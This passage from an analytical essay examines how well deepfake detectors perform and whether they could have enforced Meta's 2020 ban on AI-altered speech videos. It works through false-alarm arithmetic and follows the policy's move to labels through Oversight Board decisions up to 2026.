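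Some of the failures came from assumptions built into face-swap detection. The detectors did markedly worse when only some of the faces in a video were fake, or when someone had altered an object or a body but not the face. Two of the open-source models also did about 21 percent worse on videos that appeared to come from newer generators such as OpenAI's Sora, which can create whole scenes from scratch. Retraining mostly fixed the problem with newer generators, but not the others.

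Research from 2026 reached a similar conclusion for video. *Human–AI Ensembles Improve Deepfake Detection in Low-to-Medium Quality Videos* (Postiglione, Gortner and Subrahmanian, 2026) compared 95 detectors with 200 people. On mobile phone videos of everyday activities, the detectors' accuracy was 0.537, close to chance, while people's was 0.784. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a benchmark in which degrading the quality of the material was enough to defeat most open-source detectors. It also cites audits of commercial tools that showed a similar gap on real political deepfakes.

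Detectors have done better on still images than on video. In *Is this real?*, published in January 2026, people did no better than chance at recognising fake photographs of faces, while an algorithm did very well, but people beat the algorithm tested on video. The company Neural Defend reports in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 1B* (2026) that its detector correctly classified 95.86 percent of a set of images from Reddit, two points below its score on the same benchmark's standard test images. The best commercial video detector in Deepfake-Eval-2024 scored about 18 points lower than Neural Defend's detector did on the Reddit images.

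## Could detectors of this quality enforce the ban?

Detectors of this quality could not have enforced the ban by scanning everything people posted, because deepfakes were too rare. Dolhansky and colleagues write that fewer than one in a million videos in realistic traffic may be deepfakes. They cite no source for that figure, but if it is even roughly right, nearly every video a detector flags will be genuine. A detector that correctly classified 99 percent of deepfakes and 99 percent of genuine videos would be far better than any in the contest. Among 10 million videos with 10 deepfakes, it would probably find all 10, but it would also flag about 100,000 genuine videos.

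### Counting the false alarms

The contest's test sets hid this problem, since half of their videos were deepfakes. Weighted precision, the measure that the organisers considered and then dropped for the ranking, corrects for it:

weighted precision = TP / (TP + α × FP)

TP (true positives) is the number of deepfakes the detector flags, and FP (false positives) is the number of genuine videos it flags. The weight α is *x*/*y*, where *x* is the number of genuine videos for every deepfake on the platform and *y* is the number for every deepfake in the test set. If half the test videos are deepfakes, *y* is 1. If one in a million videos on the platform is a deepfake, α is about a million, so each false positive counts about a million times.

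At a strict setting, the winner caught 10 percent of the deepfakes among the 5,000 internet videos, with a precision of 0.980. If half of those videos were deepfakes, as in the black box test set as a whole, it caught 250 deepfakes and wrongly flagged about 5 genuine videos, or 0.2 percent of the genuine ones. With α at a million, its weighted precision is 250 / (250 + 5,000,000), or about 0.00005, which means that one flagged video in 20,000 would be a deepfake. At a loose setting, it caught 90 percent of the deepfakes with a precision of 0.539, but on the same assumption it wrongly flagged 77 percent of the genuine videos.

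| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of deepfakes caught | 10% | 90% |
| Share of genuine videos flagged | 0.2% | 77% |
| Among 10 million videos with 10 deepfakes | 1 found, about 20,000 false alarms | 9 found, about 7.7 million false alarms |
| Among 1,000 videos with 10 deepfakes | 1 found, about 2 false alarms | 9 found, about 760 false alarms |

The figure of 20,000 could easily be off by a factor of two, because it is based on about five videos. But the conclusion doesn't depend on that figure or on exactly how rare deepfakes are. If they were a hundred times more common, at one in 10,000, the strict setting would still raise about 200 false alarms for each deepfake it found. Dolhansky and colleagues set α to only 100, which corresponds to about one deepfake in a hundred videos, when they plotted weighted precision for the contest's entries, and they still reported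 that performance "drops precipitously".

The contest's ranking also did not reflect large differences in false alarms. WM finished less than 0.001 behind Seferbekov on log loss, but its precision at the strict setting was 0.929, which means nearly four times as many false alarms as Seferbekov.

### Narrowing the search

Facebook could start by running a detector on videos that users had reported, that were spreading fast or that had caught a fact-checker's attention, and have people review the results before removing anything.

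Human review would help even without a smaller pool. Meta says on the ban's policy page that it has over 15,000 reviewers. If each video took a minute to check, 20,000 false alarms would keep about 42 people busy for an eight-hour day. Facebook has enough staff for that, although it is a lot of work to find one deepfake out of ten. The loose setting's 7.7 million false alarms would take about 16,000 people, more than the whole review staff. A minute may also be too short, since Facebook wrote in *Here's how we're using AI to help detect misinformation* (2020) that deepfakes "can be difficult for even a trained reviewer to spot".

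Starting with a smaller pool makes a much bigger difference. If one video in a hundred in that pool is a deepfake, about one in three videos flagged at the strict setting would be a deepfake, but that setting would still miss nine deepfakes in ten. The loose setting would find nine in ten, but reviewers would have to watch about 770 of every 1,000 videos in the pool. A platform would probably choose something in between. At the winner's middle setting, about 3 percent of the flagged videos would be deepfakes, so reviewers would find them three times as fast as by picking videos at random, but would miss at least half of them. The detector is therefore useful for deciding which videos people should review first, but it does not come close to enforcing a ban.

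This approach also assumes that somebody looks at the videos in the pool, and Facebook's record on that is poor. In 2026 the Oversight Board, an outside body that hears appeals against Meta's moderation decisions and can overrule them, considered an AI-generated video of Haifa. The post had more than 700,000 views and six users had reported it, but neither Meta nor a fact-checker reviewed it until the Board took up the case. In another case, about a digitally altered video of a protest, the Board found that fact-checkers had not reviewed the post because they had too many others in their queue. A better detector would not have helped much with either video, because both had already drawn attention.

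### What the contest labelled and what Facebook banned

Even a detector with a perfect score in the contest could not have determined which videos broke the rule, because it was tested on whether a clip contained a swapped face, while the ban covered videos in which a person seemed to say words they had never said. The two overlap when a face is swapped onto footage of someone talking, since the new face appears to speak, but the ban did not cover silent swaps.

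Other videos broke the rule without a face swap. Someone can keep a politician's face and use AI to change the lips or the voice, which is the most direct way to fake a statement by that person. The contest did not count altered voices as fakes, and its winner missed the lip-altered videos of Putin and Kim. The contest's fakes also included "morphable mask" videos, which the ban did not cover because they involved no machine learning.

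Facebook's staff judged whether a video was a parody and whether it would mislead an average person. Meta later explained how they made the second judgement, according to the Oversight Board's *Altered Video of President Biden* (2024). Staff checked the caption for a disclaimer and looked for visible signs of editing, such as unnatural facial movements, odd pixelation when a head turned, or a mouth out of step with the sound. They also assumed a video was unlikely to mislead if it was clearly satire or showed something impossible, such as a person surfing on the moon.

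Visible flaws therefore made a video less likely to break the rule. They can also help software detect a deepfake, so the fakes that were easiest to detect were often the least likely to break the rule.

According to its policy page, Facebook needed "additional information and/or context to enforce" the rule. The Oversight Board noted in 2024 that, in earlier cases, this phrase had meant that specialist teams, not ordinary reviewers, applied a rule, and only after someone escalated a post to them. It asked Meta to clarify whether the ban worked this way. Joan Donovan had asked how platforms would look for deepfakes. If the ban did work this way, Facebook mostly waited for someone to escalate them. A detector could have sent videos to the specialists, but it would not have removed them by itself.

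### Facebook's own detector

When the results came out in June 2020, Schroepfer, speaking for Facebook, said in an interview that deepfakes were "not currently a big issue" on its platforms but that he wanted to be ready before they became one (Kahn, 2020, *Facebook contest shows just how hard it is to detect deepfakes*). He argued that even an imperfect detector could deter less skilled people from posting malicious deepfakes and make the reviewers' job easier.

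The second claim is fair, at least for a pool that Facebook had already narrowed. The first is weaker, because a detector that misses nine deepfakes in ten is not much of a deterrent, and one that catches most of them raises too many false alarms to act on. Schroepfer was more candid about the limits. According to Engadget, he told reporters that lacking automatic tools to find and act on a type of content "really limits our ability to do this well at scale".

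Facebook did not plan to use the winning model. Kahn reported that its engineers would probably borrow ideas from the model, but that if Facebook ran the same software, people could learn to trick the system by studying the public code. Facebook already had its own detector, and VentureBeat reported that the company would use the contest's findings to improve it. Schroepfer had told MIT Technology Review in September 2019 that the company was not yet using any detection method, so it must have started within the following nine months. It is unclear whether it started before or after Bickert testified.

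The contest cannot show how accurate this private detector was. In November 2020 Facebook described it in outline as eight neural networks, all built on EfficientNet and trained on the contest's data. Seferbekov's design was similar, with seven EfficientNet networks trained on the same data, so the two probably had similar weaknesses at first. But when Facebook found a new kind of deepfake, it used generative adversarial networks to make many similar ones and retrained its detector on them. This is a sensible response to the contest's main finding, that detectors struggled with unfamiliar deepfakes, but someone or something still has to catch the first example.

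Facebook gave no accuracy figure for the detector and did not say how many deepfakes it had found. In the same post, it reported that its fact-checking programme had put warnings on more than 180 million pieces of content viewed in the United States between 1 March and Election Day. Software did part of that work by finding copies of material that fact-checkers had already debunked. Matching copies is much easier than recognising a new deepfake, and it suits a ban on rare videos quite well, because once staff have judged one copy of a notorious fake, software can look for the rest.

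### Removals under the ban

The best-known removal came in March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. A deepfake showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. Nathaniel Gleicher, Meta's head of security policy, said the video had appeared on a reportedly hacked website before spreading across the internet. Meta removed it for breaking its manipulated media policy and warned other platforms.

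It is not clear that a detector played any part. Gleicher said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Facebook removed a deepfake video of Zelensky* that "our teams identified and removed" the video. Hetzner and Kahn (2022) write in *Volodymyr Zelenskyy slams ‘childish’ viral deepfake* that Meta acted "once alerted", which suggests that the company learned of it from outside.

The video also fit the rule poorly, because the ban covered only edits that an average person would not notice. The video showed Zelensky's head crudely placed on a pale, motionless body, and Ukrainians ridiculed it. Meta was right to take down a fake order to surrender during a war, but it seems to have based the decision more on the possible harm than on the wording of its policy.

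The ban did not cover the altered Biden video that reached the Oversight Board. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a seven-second clip of the president placing an "I Voted" sticker above his adult granddaughter's chest. Someone had looped the footage so that he seemed to be touching her inappropriately, and the caption called him a paedophile. When another user reported the post as hate speech, Meta's systems closed the report without a review. A human reviewer left the post up on appeal. Nobody had used AI to make the clip or given Biden false words, so it met neither of the ban's conditions.

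### From removal to labels

In February 2024 the Oversight Board agreed that the Biden clip could stay up but called the policy incoherent. It wanted Meta to extend the policy to audio, actions and ordinary editing, not just video, speech and AI. It also wanted Meta to label manipulated media that broke no other rule instead of removing it.

The decision contains the best evidence that detection shaped the ban. Meta told the Board that when it introduced the rule, it considered videos involving speech the most misleading and the "easiest to reliably detect". Less than three months before the ban, however, Schroepfer had said that there was "not a lot of good technology in identifying them right now" (Fortune, 2019). Speech videos may have been easier to detect than other videos, but Facebook had little reason to think it could detect them reliably.

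The Board wrote that telling AI-made content from authentic or conventionally edited content was "not technically feasible, especially at scale", and used this as an argument against a rule that depended on the distinction. Its main argument for labels was that they restrict free expression less than removal does. Accuracy also matters to that argument, because wrongly labeling a genuine video does less damage than deleting it.

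Bickert announced in April 2024 that Meta would follow this advice. *Altered Video of President Biden*, Meta's formal reply to the Board, gives the same reasons as her announcement. Meta accepted that the ban was too narrow, having written it when realistic AI content was rare and the main worry was video. It agreed that removal risked restricting speech unnecessarily. It also cited consultations with more than 120 outside organisations and experts, and a survey of over 23,000 people in 13 countries, in which 82 percent favoured warning labels on AI content showing people saying things they had not said. Meta started labelling in May 2024 and planned to stop removing videos solely under the ban from July, four and a half years after the ban began.

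Poor detection was not among Meta's stated reasons for the new policy, but the policy still had that problem. The company promised to label AI-generated material "that we can detect". It meant material that carried industry-standard signals, such as information that an AI tool writes into a file, or material whose uploader disclosed using AI. In its report on the contest's results, Facebook had already suggested looking beyond the images to a video's origin and context. Signals and disclosure work well for people who are not trying to hide anything, but someone who sets out to deceive can decline to disclose and can use a tool that leaves no signal.

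### The rule in 2026

As of August 2026, Meta's *Misinformation* standard required users to disclose realistic video or audio that they had created or altered digitally, and Meta could penalise those who did not. Meta could also label such material when it created a particularly high risk of deceiving the public on an important matter, but did not promise to. It no longer removed videos just for being deepfakes, though it still had to remove any that broke another rule, such as the one against voter interference. Fact-checkers continued to rate posts outside the United States, while within the country Meta relied on Community Notes, which let users add context to one another's posts.

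The labels have not worked well for video. In its decision on the Haifa video, the Oversight Board (2026) found that even the standard AI label depended on users disclosing what they had done or on someone escalating the post to Meta's policy team, which rarely happened. The Board called these methods "neither robust nor comprehensive enough" for the amount of AI-generated content on the platform.

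On 17 September 2026 the Board ordered Meta to take down two more deepfakes, one of a Scottish councillor and one of a Muslim campaigner, and made nine recommendations (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). The councillor's case is close to what Bickert had described to Congress. The video, posted in November 2025, appeared to show the councillor saying that refugees were welcome "even if they rape our women". It was realistic, although the sound did not quite match her face. The 2020 ban would probably have covered it.

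In the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, the councillor and another user reported the video. Meta's systems did not prioritize it for human review, either then or when both appealed. After the Board raised the case, Meta reviewed the video and decided that it broke no rule and did not need an AI label. A majority of the Board ordered its removal as hate speech against refugees. If it had not been hate speech, most members would have kept it up with a "High Risk" label. A minority would have removed it as misinformation, partly because Meta applies so few AI labels in practice.
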